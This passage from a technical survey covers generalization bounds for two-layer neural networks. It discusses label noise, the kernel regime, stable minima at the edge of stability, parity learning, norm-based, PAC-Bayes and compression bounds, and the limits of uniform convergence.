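The dimension d doesn't appear in the limit on V. For low-degree polynomials the sample sizes are reasonable, which is rare among bounds for two-layer networks. For a cosine, the limit grows exponentially with the frequency, while the Barron norm grows only quadratically. The paper's examples after the first are too optimistic because they leave out a square. For quadratic functions, they give a limit on V proportional to the coefficients, but multiplying a target by 10 multiplies V by 100.

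### Noisy labels

Independent label noise of variance s² raises the average of V by s² Σ 1/λ_i, which is at least 2ns². The leading term of the bound therefore stays at about 2s or more, no matter how large the sample is. In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) prove a stronger result for linear regression. If the eigenvalues of the data covariance fall like i^(−α) with α > 1, any fit whose training error is below the noise level has a squared norm that grows at least like n^α. They conclude that existing norm-based bounds that ignore the data are necessarily loose in this case.

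The usual remedy is to stop the network from fitting the noise. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) add a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their initial values. For a wide network, the leading term of their bound is about (λ/2)√(V/n), where λ² is the penalty level and V now comes from the clean labels. Another term is of order s/λ, so λ must grow slowly with n. The guarantee is nearly as good as without noise, but we can no longer compute the bound from the data because we don't observe the clean labels.

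Their experiments tested an equivalent method, which gives each training example an extra variable that can absorb the noise in its label. On CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels corrupted, a ResNet-34 trained this way with the squared loss reached 83.9% test accuracy, compared with 78.7% for ordinary training with early stopping. Hu and colleagues think this network was probably outside the kernel regime, so their theory doesn't explain the result. *Regularization Matters*, by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), confirms that training with noisy labels in the kernel regime needs some such measure. The error of plain gradient descent stays away from zero unless training stops at the right time, while an ℓ2 penalty achieves the minimax rate.

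### Near-duplicate inputs

Two nearly parallel inputs make H nearly singular. V then becomes very large if their labels disagree, but hardly changes if they agree. In either case, the sufficient width in the training-speed theorem grows, because it contains the factor 1/λ₀⁴, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. For inputs 1° apart, λ₀ is below 0.003 and this factor is more than 10¹⁰.

That sensitivity helps find bad labels. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (Ki, Choi and Chung, 2023) scores each training example by how much V falls when that example is removed. When 20% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, were randomized, checking the highest-scoring examples first found the corrupted ones almost as fast as possible. On CIFAR-10, removing the 40% of examples with the lowest scores lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy fell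 most when the highest-scoring examples were removed first, so many of them were unusual but correctly labelled images. These results are evidence that V measures something relevant even for deep networks, although they test the ordering of examples and not the bound.

### When the kernel changes during training

The matrix H describes the network at the start of training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested how informative it is about ordinary networks. They labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of successive eigenfunctions of a network's initial kernel, so each task had a larger kernel norm than the one before. Accuracy fell along this sequence for both the networks and their linear approximations, so the kernel norm correctly ranked the tasks by difficulty.

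It did not predict the accuracies. The linear approximations did much better than the networks on these tasks, but convolutional networks did better than their approximations when the target was a linear classifier. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, some networks did much better than their linear approximations, mostly when the training set was large. The kernel also changed during training and became more aligned with the labels. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon (2021) attribute networks' better performance outside the kernel regime to such changes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task. The change speeds up fitting, but it lowered test accuracy on some of the eigenfunction tasks.

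## Networks trained without a norm penalty

In the bound for penalized networks, the penalty keeps the path norm small. Practitioners seldom use such a penalty, and the unpenalized networks in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments generalized about as well as the penalized ones. The target's norm can explain this only if gradient descent finds a small-norm fit without the penalty.

### Gradient descent on a very wide network

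E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, train both layers of a two-layer network by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on inputs of length 1. The input weights w_k start as random unit vectors and the output weights a_k as +β or −β. The paper compares this network with a random-feature model, which is the same network with its input weights frozen at their initial values.

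The two models behave alike when the network is very wide. The output is a sum of m terms, so changing it by 1 takes a change of about 1/m in each output weight. The gradient for w_k is proportional to a_k, which stays small, so the input weights move even less. With β = 1/√m, the two models' outputs differ by at most order 1/(λ√m) throughout training, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix divided by n. The proof requires a width of order n²/λ⁴. Since λ is at most 1/n, this width is at least of order n⁶, or about 10²⁴ hidden units for 10,000 examples.

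Such a network fits any labels exponentially fast. But apart from its initial function it learns what a kernel method would, so the lower bounds for kernel methods apply. Using Barron's version, E and colleagues prove that for some target with Barron norm at most Q the root-mean-square error is at least a constant times

Q / (d (n + 1)^(1/d)),

however long training runs. Early stopping therefore doesn't help. In 100 dimensions, halving this bound takes 2^100 times as many samples. As with Barron's original bound, the factor 1/d keeps this one from proving a large error, but Hsu's bound for parities does. With a million samples and a parity of 10 out of 100 bits, the error averages at least 99.99999% of the target's variance.

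If a network's input weights stay fixed during training, the kernel norm for their initial distribution replaces the Barron norm. E and colleagues prove an a priori bound without a penalty for noiseless labels and m > n. The population risk is of order 1/m + 1/√n if training stops at time √n/m. The constant depends on the largest output weight needed to represent the target with the initial distribution, and a target that is a single neuron has no such representation.

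Their experiment used that target, σ(x₁), with 50 samples in ten dimensions. At width 4 the random-feature model failed to fit the data, while the network fitted them and generalized. At width 50 the network did slightly better than the random-feature model but worse than it had at width 4, and at width 1,000 the two were almost identical. The theorem would require a width of more than 10¹⁰ here, so kernel behaviour appeared at a much smaller width than the proof requires. In a second experiment, the unpenalized network had a large test error at large widths, while a network with a path-norm penalty did not.

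### Weights that move

If the network's output is divided by m, each weight has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink as m grows. Under this mean-field scaling, the input weights can turn towards useful directions, but training may still be slow. *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Wojtowytsch and E, 2020) proves that for some reasonably smooth targets, the population risk falls no faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), where t is training time and d is the input dimension. At that rate, halving the risk takes at least four times as long in 10 dimensions and at least 24 million times as long in 100 dimensions.

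The cause is a limit on how fast the path norm can grow. If time is scaled appropriately, the risk falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the units' weights. The risk can't fall below zero, so the weights' root-mean-square displacement by time t is at most √(R₀t), where R₀ is the initial risk. The path norm is at most half the mean squared size of the weights, so it grows at most linearly in t. If the weights start near zero and R₀ = 0.5, the path norm at time 100 is at most about 25.

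Fitting a target with infinite Barron norm more closely requires networks of ever larger norm, and so ever more training time. The argument does not imply this slowdown for a target of small norm. It also does not guarantee that the network's norm will be small when training ends, because the upper limit on that norm keeps rising during training.

### How the step size limits the path norm

Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it cannot settle at some minima. Let z be the displacement from a minimum along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ. Near the minimum, a step of size η changes z to (1 − ηλ)z, which grows in magnitude if λ exceeds 2/η. So gradient descent can settle only at stable minima, where the largest curvature, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, is at most 2/η. In practice, the largest curvature often rises during training until it hovers around 2/η, which is called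 the edge of stability.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, use this to bound a weighted path norm. Their network is a sum of units a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k), with thresholds b_k, plus a constant. The argument is simplest at zero training loss, where the Hessian is the average of qqᵀ over the training inputs. Here q is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The Hessian's top eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the mean of q.

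The output constant contributes 1 to that squared length. Each unit contributes two squares, one from a_k and one from w_k and b_k together, and a sum of two squares is at least twice the product. This gives

Σ_k |a_k| ‖w_k‖ g_k ≤ 1/η − 1/2, with g_k = p² h √(1 + |c|²).

Here p is the fraction of training inputs that activate the unit, h is the unit's average activation on those inputs after scaling w_k to length 1, and c is the mean of those inputs. The paper uses the smaller of g_k and its value for the same hinge facing the other way. If the training loss L is positive and the inputs have length at most R, the right side increases by (R + 1)√(2L). The inequality holds for networks of any width.

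The factor p² gives rarely active units very small weights. For h = 0.1, a unit that is active on half the inputs has a weight of about 0.025. A unit that is active on one input in a thousand, near distance 1 from the origin, has a weight of about 1.4 × 10^(−7), so its coefficient can be 180,000 times as large for the same contribution to the weighted norm.

### Shattering the data

When inputs are uniform on the unit ball, a unit whose hinge is at distance ε from the edge has a weight of order ε^(d+2) in the weighted norm. Liang and colleagues bound the mean squared error of stable minima at the training inputs for this case. They assume that the label noise is Gaussian, that the target satisfies roughly the same weighted-norm limit, and that the network fits every label at least as closely as the target does. They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method over targets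 with bounded weighted norm. The table gives the exponents of 1/n and the factor by which n must grow to halve the error. It also gives this factor for weight decay on targets with bounded ordinary path norm.

| Dimension d | Exponent proved for stable minima | Best possible exponent | Growth in n, best possible | Growth in n, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
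| 5 | 0.096 | 0.333 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.182 | 45 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.9 |

Functions made of rarely active units determine the best possible rate, n^(−2/(d+1)). We cut many disjoint caps of depth ε off the ball and place one unit on each, with a coefficient of order 1/ε so that it reaches height 1. About ε^(−(d−1)/2) caps fit, and each contains a fraction of about ε^((d+1)/2) of the inputs. If ε = n^(−2/(d+1)), a cap contains about one training input, so we can't tell from noisy labels which units are switched on. The caps together contain a fraction of about ε of the inputs, so the error is of order ε. In ten dimensions with a million samples, ε is about 0.08, ignoring constants.

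The weighted path norm of such a function is only of order ε^((d+3)/2), but its ordinary path norm is of order n, so a path-norm penalty would exclude it.

These hard targets have very large Barron norms, so the lower bound doesn't show that gradient descent fails on targets of small norm. A companion theorem gives a lower bound of the same rate on the largest generalization gap among all stable networks. This means that, for some distributions, there are stable networks with a gap at least that large, but the theorem doesn't show that training finds them.

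The experiments are more direct, because their target is a linear function w·x with w of length 1, which two hinges can represent with a path norm of 2. Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 hidden units on 512 samples in ten dimensions with noise of variance 1. With η = 0.9 and no weight decay, the curvature oscillated around 2.2, as the theory predicts. Most units ended up active on at most 10% of the inputs but kept large weights, a pattern the researchers call neural shattering. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the same as for a network that reproduces the noise. With η = 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055.

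The target's mean square is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the unpenalized network's error was about 13 times that of a network that always outputs 0. The network trained with weight decay did only modestly better than one that always outputs 0. The two networks were also trained with different step sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Still, the target had norm 2, and gradient descent without the penalty did not find a small-norm fit in this run.

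In a second experiment, with the same kind of target and 32 to 512 samples, the fitted exponent for unpenalized training fell to about 0.1 at d = 5, close to the guaranteed 0.096 and far from the best possible 0.333. With weight decay it stayed above 0.5.

### Data that resist shattering

The ball is an unfavourable case because so much of its volume lies near the edge. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to other input distributions using half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. A hinge that passes through a point of depth T is active on at least a fraction T of the data, so its weight g_k can't be tiny. The step size therefore limits the ordinary path norm in the region of high depth. Outside that region there is almost no control, and the bound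 adds the probability that an input falls there.

If the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, the generalization gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)). For lines (m = 1), this is n^(−1/6) for every d, although the constant may still depend on d. In a test with inputs on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in 10 dimensions as in 500.

Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the other extreme, because every input can have its own unit that is zero at all the others. A network of at most n such units fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a top curvature of at most 1 + 3/n. For n = 1,000, this solution is stable for every step size up to about 1.99, and no stable minimum exists beyond 2. The step size therefore does not prevent the network from memorizing random labels. The construction depends on the thresholds b_k. Without them, every unit is active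 on about half of the inputs when these are uniformly distributed on the sphere, and the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4).

Experimental results are consistent with this. In 50 dimensions with noise of variance 1, the network trained on sphere data had a final error of 1.02 against the noiseless target, while the one trained on data from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. With 30,000 inputs labelled by the same function, gradient descent fitted the noise quickly on Gaussian inputs but fitted little of it for tens of thousands of steps on MNIST images.

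A fully connected network has no guarantee when its inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere. Images are often normalized to lie near a sphere, yet convolutional networks generalize on them. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study a two-layer network in which each unit sees only a patch of m coordinates at a time and averages its output over all patches. The weights g_k then depend on the collection of patches instead of the whole inputs. For inputs uniform on the sphere, the coordinates in a small patch are all close to zero, so the patches lie near the origin and a hinge can rarely isolate one. The generalization gap for small patches is therefore at most of order n^(−1/6).

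The paper calls this bound non-vacuous, but the term refers to its rate. At n = 50,000 the factor n^(−1/6) is 0.16, and the bound multiplies it by an unstated polynomial in the number of patches. A CIFAR-10 image has 900 patches of size 3 × 3.

Even with small patches, a network can memorize any labels at a stable minimum if every example contains a patch of maximal length that occurs nowhere else, because a unit can isolate that patch. This seems not to happen in natural images. On CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variance of the 3 × 3 colour patches, while more than 100 are needed for whole images. Liang and colleagues added noise to the labels and trained fully connected and convolutional networks with η = 0.2. Both reached the edge of stability, but the fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional network's error stayed near the noise level.

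The target's norm does not appear in any of these bounds on the gap. They hold for all bounded labels, so the architecture and the positions of the inputs keep the gap small. The target matters only for the training error, which can be low at a stable minimum only if some function of small weighted norm fits the labels.

### Parity and training time

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the question of whether a compact network can represent a target from the question of whether training can find that network. Parities can be easy to represent but slow to learn. The parity of k out of d bits has a modest Barron norm, and a small number of exact labels is enough to identify it. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn parities by stochastic gradient descent, but only after about d^(O(k)) steps. Accuracy stays at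 chance for a long time and then jumps.

The delay in learning is explained by how small the first gradient is. For labels y = ±1, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the average of x_i σ'(w·x) y. If bit i belongs to the parity, x_i y is the product of the other k − 1 bits, and otherwise it is a product of k + 1 bits. The gradient is therefore a Fourier coefficient of σ'(w·x), of order k − 1 for a relevant bit and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. If the unit weighs all bits equally, its coefficients of the same order are equal, and the squares of all coefficients sum to at most 1. The gradient for a relevant bit therefore has magnitude at most 1/√N, where N = (d choose k − 1).

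Sampling noise hides a signal of that size in an average over fewer than about N samples. With d = 100, N is 4,950 for k = 3 and 1.9 × 10¹² for k = 10. Barak and colleagues show that during the plateau, training steadily amplifies the weights on the relevant bits rather than searching blindly, although this progress is not visible in the loss or the accuracy.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask whether width can replace samples. Their learner receives each gradient with an error of up to τ and can't change its input weights if all the gradients it receives are zero. They measure width by the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the hidden units' outputs, since a thousand nearly identical units provide no more information than one. Once the relevant bits are known, a width of order k represents the parity,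 whatever d is. To discover them, the effective width at the start must be at least of order d^(k−2) τ². For units with nonnegative weights this sharpens to d^(k−1) τ², which a matching construction attains up to logarithms. Averaging over n fresh samples gives τ² of about 1/n, so

effective width × samples ≈ d^(k−1).

This last step is an approximation, because the hidden units change while the samples accumulate. In small experiments with k = 3 and d from 5 to 11, the effective width summed over training steps grew roughly like d². At d = 10, wider networks always fitted the training set sooner, but beyond a certain width they took longer to reach good test accuracy. This delay was shortest with strong weight decay. So the obstacle at smaller widths is finding the bits, and norm control matters again at large width.

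### How far training finds small norms

The results above rest on different assumptions.

| Setting | Step size | Width | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regime, E and colleagues | infinitely small | at least order n⁶ | any for fitting, noiseless for the risk bound |
| Mean-field scaling, Wojtowytsch and E | infinitely small | any | from a reasonably smooth target |
| Stable minima on the ball, Liang and colleagues | finite, below 2 | any | Gaussian noise for the error, any bounded labels for the gap |
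| Subspaces, spheres and patches, Liang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues | finite, below 2 | any | any bounded labels |
| Parity, Singh and colleagues | gradients with error τ | effective width | noiseless |

In the kernel regime, as in the linear model used to derive the FP-norm, training without a penalty provably finds a small-norm fit. But the norm in the kernel regime is a kernel norm, which is infinite for a single neuron in high dimension.

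*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a single ReLU unit trained by gradient descent with a constant, sufficiently small step size. After some iteration, the set of inputs that activate the unit stops changing, and training becomes linear regression on those inputs. Gradient descent then converges to the fit closest to the weights at that iteration, so the final weights are small only if those weights were.

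None of these results proves that unpenalized training on the squared loss ends with a network whose Barron norm is close to the target's. A finite step size limits only a weaker norm, to which rarely active units add almost nothing. For the linear target on the ball, training with noisy labels ended far from a small-norm fit. In theory, weight decay provides the missing guarantee if training reaches the global minimum.

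## Bounds computed from the trained network

No theorem guarantees that ordinary training on the squared loss finds a fit with small Barron norm, but one can compute a norm of the trained weights and use it in an a posteriori bound on the generalization gap.

### How the measures grow with width

The oldest measure of complexity is the number of parameters. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025), the tightest bounds of this type limit the gap between training and test error to about √(parameters × layers / n), up to logarithmic factors. For the two-layer CIFAR-10 network in the random-label experiment, this is about 7, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

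Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Several use the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). This product can be very large even for modest weights. Ledent and colleagues consider L layers whose matrices have rank r, with every nonzero singular value equal to 1. The number of samples that the bound requires then grows like r^L, which is 10^10 for ten layers of rank 10. Bounds that use the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector) grow more slowly with depth. Even so, Ledent and colleagues describe norm-based bounds as largely vacuous.

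Width is also a problem for bounds on two-layer networks. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The test error kept falling after the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels, while the existing complexity measures grew. On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of the hidden weights eventually grew with width because of the random initial weights, which contain no information about the data. The distance between the initial and final weights shrank.

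Their own bound therefore multiplies the distance that each hidden unit's input weights have moved by the length of its output weights. It also contains a term √(m/n), because these quantities are not known before training. Both the bound and the test error fell as the networks got wider. The bound's values were around 10^5, however, so it was useful at most for comparing networks.

The table shows how the main measures grow in an idealized network with one output. The inputs have d = 1,024 coordinates and length 1, each w_k starts as a random vector of length 1, and each a_k is ±1/√m. Training moves the hidden weights by a total distance of 1 at every width. Each entry is a measure divided by √n for n = 13,007, omitting constants and logarithms.

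| Measure | Width 1,024 | Width 262,144 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, √(dm) | 9.0 | 144 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Path norm | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2018 | 0.31 | 4.6 |
| Path norm of the distance from initialization, plus a term for the initial weights | 0.015 | 0.11 |

All five measures grow at most like √m. The Frobenius and path norms include the full length of the initial weights, which is √m. The last measure depends on the initial weights only through the hidden units' initial outputs on the training inputs. For random weights in 1,024 dimensions, these outputs are about 45 times smaller than the weights.

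### Distance from the initial weights

The distance from initialization should stay small, because *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that stochastic gradient descent keeps it at a value independent of the width. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves that this distance alone bounds both the output of a ReLU network and its gradient, regardless of the number of hidden units.

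Lei and Xie, in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine this distance with the path norm. Let w_k⁰ be the initial input weights of unit k, and let

D = |a_1| ‖w_1 − w_1⁰‖ + … + |a_m| ‖w_m − w_m⁰‖,

with Euclidean lengths. Suppose the network has one output, the inputs have length 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

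population risk − empirical risk ≤ C [ ‖a‖ √S + D + √ln(1/δ) ] / √n.

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the vector of output weights, S is the average over the training inputs of Σ_k σ(w_k⁰·x_i)², and C contains constants and logarithms of the width. The theorem also covers networks with several outputs and any activation with bounded slope.

The proof splits the network into the function it would compute with its initial input weights, Σ a_k σ(w_k⁰·x), and the change due to training those weights. The initial hidden layer is fixed, so the first part is linear in the output weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its correlation with random signs by ‖a‖√(S/n).

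The change is a sum of terms a_k [σ(w_k·x) − σ(w_k⁰·x)]. We divide each bracket by the distance ‖w_k − w_k⁰‖ and multiply a_k by the same distance. The absolute values of the new coefficients sum to D, so the change's correlation with random signs is at most D times the largest correlation a single quotient can have. The argument is the same as for the ordinary path norm, except that the ReLU's scaling property no longer helps, because scaling w_k does not scale the difference between the two ReLU terms.

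Lei and Xie instead sort the possible displacements into shells, each covering distances from some r to 2r. Within a shell, the numerator has complexity at most of order 2r/√n and the denominator is at least r, so r cancels. Taking the maximum over the m units and the shells, whose number grows only logarithmically, adds a factor of order √(ln m). For units that have hardly moved, they use a separate argument based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

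They also prove a lower bound for the class in which the hidden weights move a total distance of at most R and ‖a‖ is at most A. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest initial w_k. If R ≥ r₀, the complexity is at least

A [ (R − r₀) / (4√2) + √S / (2√2) ] / √n.

To obtain the first term, we set all output weights to zero except that of the unit with the shortest initial weights. This unit can represent Aσ(w·x) for every w of length up to R − r₀. Since t = σ(t) − σ(−t), these functions have at least half the complexity of linear functions. The largest possible D in the class is AR, so the upper and lower bounds agree up to a factor of order √(ln m) when R is much larger than r₀. In the idealized network of the table, R and r₀ are about equal, so the movement of the weights contributes almost nothing to the lower bound.

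Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish 1s from 7s on 13,007 MNIST images and airplanes from automobiles on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They scaled every image to length 1. The widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 on MNIST and from 64 to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. They ran each setting five times. The widest MNIST network has about 270 million weights, or 20,000 per image. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both data sets, and none of the other bounds they computed did so in every setting.

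Putting the idealized network into the two bounds, with their constants and δ = 0.01, shows roughly where such values come from. The bound from the ordinary path norm is 1.2 at width 1,024 and 18 at width 262,144. The bound from D is between 0.2 and 0.6 at width 1,024 and between 0.6 and 1.0 at width 262,144, depending on how strongly the inputs point in one common direction. The increase with width comes mostly from S and disappears if the initial weights have variance of order 1/m instead of 1/d, as Lei and Xie's remark on initialization requires.

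A value below 1 is a large improvement on 10^5, but it is still a weak guarantee here. Guessing has an error of 0.5 on a two-class problem, and the bound limits only the generalization gap, so we have to add the training loss to bound the test loss. The tasks are also easy, and training stopped as soon as the training error was below 0.1.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

The bounds so far cover every network in a class equally. A PAC-Bayes bound gives some networks more weight than others. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution P over all networks, called the prior. Training then returns a second distribution Q, the posterior, and we make each prediction with a network drawn from Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, the version in Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), *Bound to Disagree*, is

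mean risk ≤ mean empirical risk + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

with means over Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the mean of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero if Q = P and large if Q concentrates on networks that were unlikely under P.

If P is a normal distribution with variance s² per weight around the initial weights, and Q is the same distribution around the trained weights, then KL is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2s². The distance from initialization therefore matters here too. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, keeping the square root below 0.05 requires a KL of at most 289. The trained weights can then be at most 2.4 from the initial weights if s = 0.1, and at most 0.24 if s = 0.01. So we want s to be large, but the network has to keep a low training error when we add noise of that size to every weight.

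That requirement is hard to meet. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added noise with s = 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%.

Compression bounds follow the same principle with a different prior. If we fix a code in advance and the trained network takes ℓ bits to write down, we can give it a prior probability of roughly 2^(−ℓ), and the gap is at most

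√( (ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For 50,000 images, a gap of at most 0.1 requires a description no longer than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes. A million weights don't fit in that space, so the usual method is to train only a few hundred numbers that determine all the weights, and to round those numbers coarsely.

A bound can also come from compressing the sample, if the training method would return the same network from only k of the n examples. The other n − k examples then behave almost like fresh test data, but the bound needs an extra term to account for the choice of which k to keep. In Bazinet and colleagues' formula, this term is about 0.09 for k = 100 and n = 50,000.

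PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a network with noisy weights, and compression bounds usually apply to the compressed network, rather than to the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend the guarantee to the original network by using the fact that it can err only where the modified network errs or where the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so they estimate its rate on separate unlabelled inputs and add it to the bound.

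### The current numbers

Göring and colleagues avoid the weights altogether. They take the activations of the last hidden layer and classify each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in that layer. Their bound is the sum of three limits:

- the error of this vote on images held out from training,
- the rate at which the vote and the network disagree,
- the rate at which the network disagrees with a copy trained on four fifths of the data.

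They compare it with earlier work, including PAC-Bayes bounds by Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and by Pérez-Ortiz and coauthors (2021), and a compression bound by Lotfi and coauthors (2022).

| Data | Bound | Certified network | Test error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy | fully connected, noisy weights | 2.5% | 17% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz | fully connected, noisy weights | 1.4% | 2.3% |
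| MNIST | Lotfi | convolutional, compressed | 1% | 11.6% |
| MNIST | Göring | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi | convolutional, compressed | not given | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet | ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring | fully connected | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

These guarantees are far better than any obtained from the norm of a target function. The theorem for penalized networks, for example, is vacuous on MNIST. But for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which is the closest to the two-layer networks in the theory, the upper bound on the error is above 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

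The tightest bounds also depend heavily on held-out data. With 10,000 labelled test images and an observed error of 4.3%, an elementary inequality guarantees an error below 5.6% with 95% confidence, which is better than the 12.4% in the table. Göring and colleagues describe their proof as part of this hold-out tradition. Its advantage over a plain test is that the three parts of the bound can be measured separately. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 they are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2% before the allowance for sampling error, and the largest comes from the nearest-neighbour vote.

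An experiment by Göring and colleagues suggests that this part matters for generalization. They trained six-layer networks on SVHN with a penalty that pushes the activations of same-class images apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while the nearest-neighbour vote got worse and test accuracy fell towards chance. However, a penalty this strong may damage the network in other ways too.

### Do the measures track test error?

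Even a vacuous bound could be informative if it were larger for networks that generalize worse. Jiang and coauthors tested this in 2020 for more than a dozen measures. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), they found that many of the measures correlate negatively with generalization. Bazinet and colleagues mention the same problem for norm-based bounds.

Width alone can make the path norm rank networks in the wrong order. In a wider network, the initial weights increase the path norm, while the test error falls. E and colleagues found a similar mismatch between path norm and accuracy in their penalty experiments.

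Such a test cannot count for or against a bound that depends on the target's norm, because the target, and therefore its norm, is the same for every network trained on the same data. The corresponding test for these bounds keeps the network fixed and varies the target, as in the experiments with sine waves and with eigenfunctions of the kernel. The error rose with the norm in those experiments, but it would also have risen with many other measures of difficulty.

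### Where uniform convergence fails

Bounds based on Rademacher complexity hold for a whole class of functions at once, a property called uniform convergence. One can shrink the class, for instance to the networks that gradient descent finds, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) prove in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this is not always enough to give a useful bound. In their examples, every classifier that gradient descent returns has a test error below a small ε, yet the tightest two-sided uniform convergence bound over these classifiers is larger than 1 − ε.

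This can happen even with a linear classifier. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input is sy, where s² = 1/(2n) and n = 1,000 is the number of training examples. The other 100,000 coordinates are independent normal noise with variance 1/100,000, so the noise has length about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the direction Σ y_i x_i.

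On a fresh input, y(w·x) is then the sum of ns², which is 0.5, and noise with standard deviation 0.1. The classifier is wrong only if the noise is more than five standard deviations below its mean, which happens on fewer than one in a million inputs, so it generalizes almost perfectly.

Now we flip the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set. The flipped set is just as likely to be drawn as the original. The same classifier misclassifies all 1,000 flipped examples, because the noise it memorized now contributes −1 to y(w·x), which makes y(w·x) about −0.5. So for nearly every sample, the set of classifiers that gradient descent can return contains one with sample error 1 and population error near 0. The largest gap between sample and population error over this set is therefore close to 1, and by the Rademacher theorem the complexity of the set is at least about 1/2.

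In this example, the result affects bounds that contain the target's norm. The linear function of smallest norm with y h(x) ≥ 1 on every input is x₁/s, whose weight vector has length 1/s = √(2n), or about 45. A norm-based bound is of order (1/s)/√n = √2 and therefore vacuous, although learning succeeds. A small target norm is not necessary for good generalization. But when the target's norm is much smaller than √n, deviations in the low-norm class are small in both directions by the Rademacher theorem, so no such example can exist inside that class. The result also applies only to plain gradient descent, not to a network that minimizes a penalized objective.

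The word "two-sided" matters because the bad classifier in the example looks worse on the sample than it really is, whereas a generalization bound only has to exclude classifiers that look better than they are. A one-sided statement about the same set of classifiers would be true, but only because we already know that they all have small test error.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes two later replies, one by Negrea and coauthors and one by Bartlett and coauthors. Both recover useful bounds from uniform convergence in similar problems, but only by studying either a substitute for the trained predictor or a more restricted problem. In the linear example, the natural substitute is the classifier without its noise weights. It makes no errors on the original or the flipped sample, and it disagrees with the trained classifier on fewer than one in a million fresh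 inputs.

### Why no such bound is tight for every problem

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit, which applies to any estimate of the risk computed only from the training set and the trained function. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If the sample size is at most half the VC dimension, every such estimate of the risk is wrong by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of training method and distribution that the paper considers.

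The hinge construction can fit any labeling of m points with m hidden units, so the theorem applies to a two-layer network with at least 2n hidden units. To derive the 1/8, we take 2n equally likely inputs that the network can label in every way. The sample contains at most half of them. Let h be a trained function that fits the sample.

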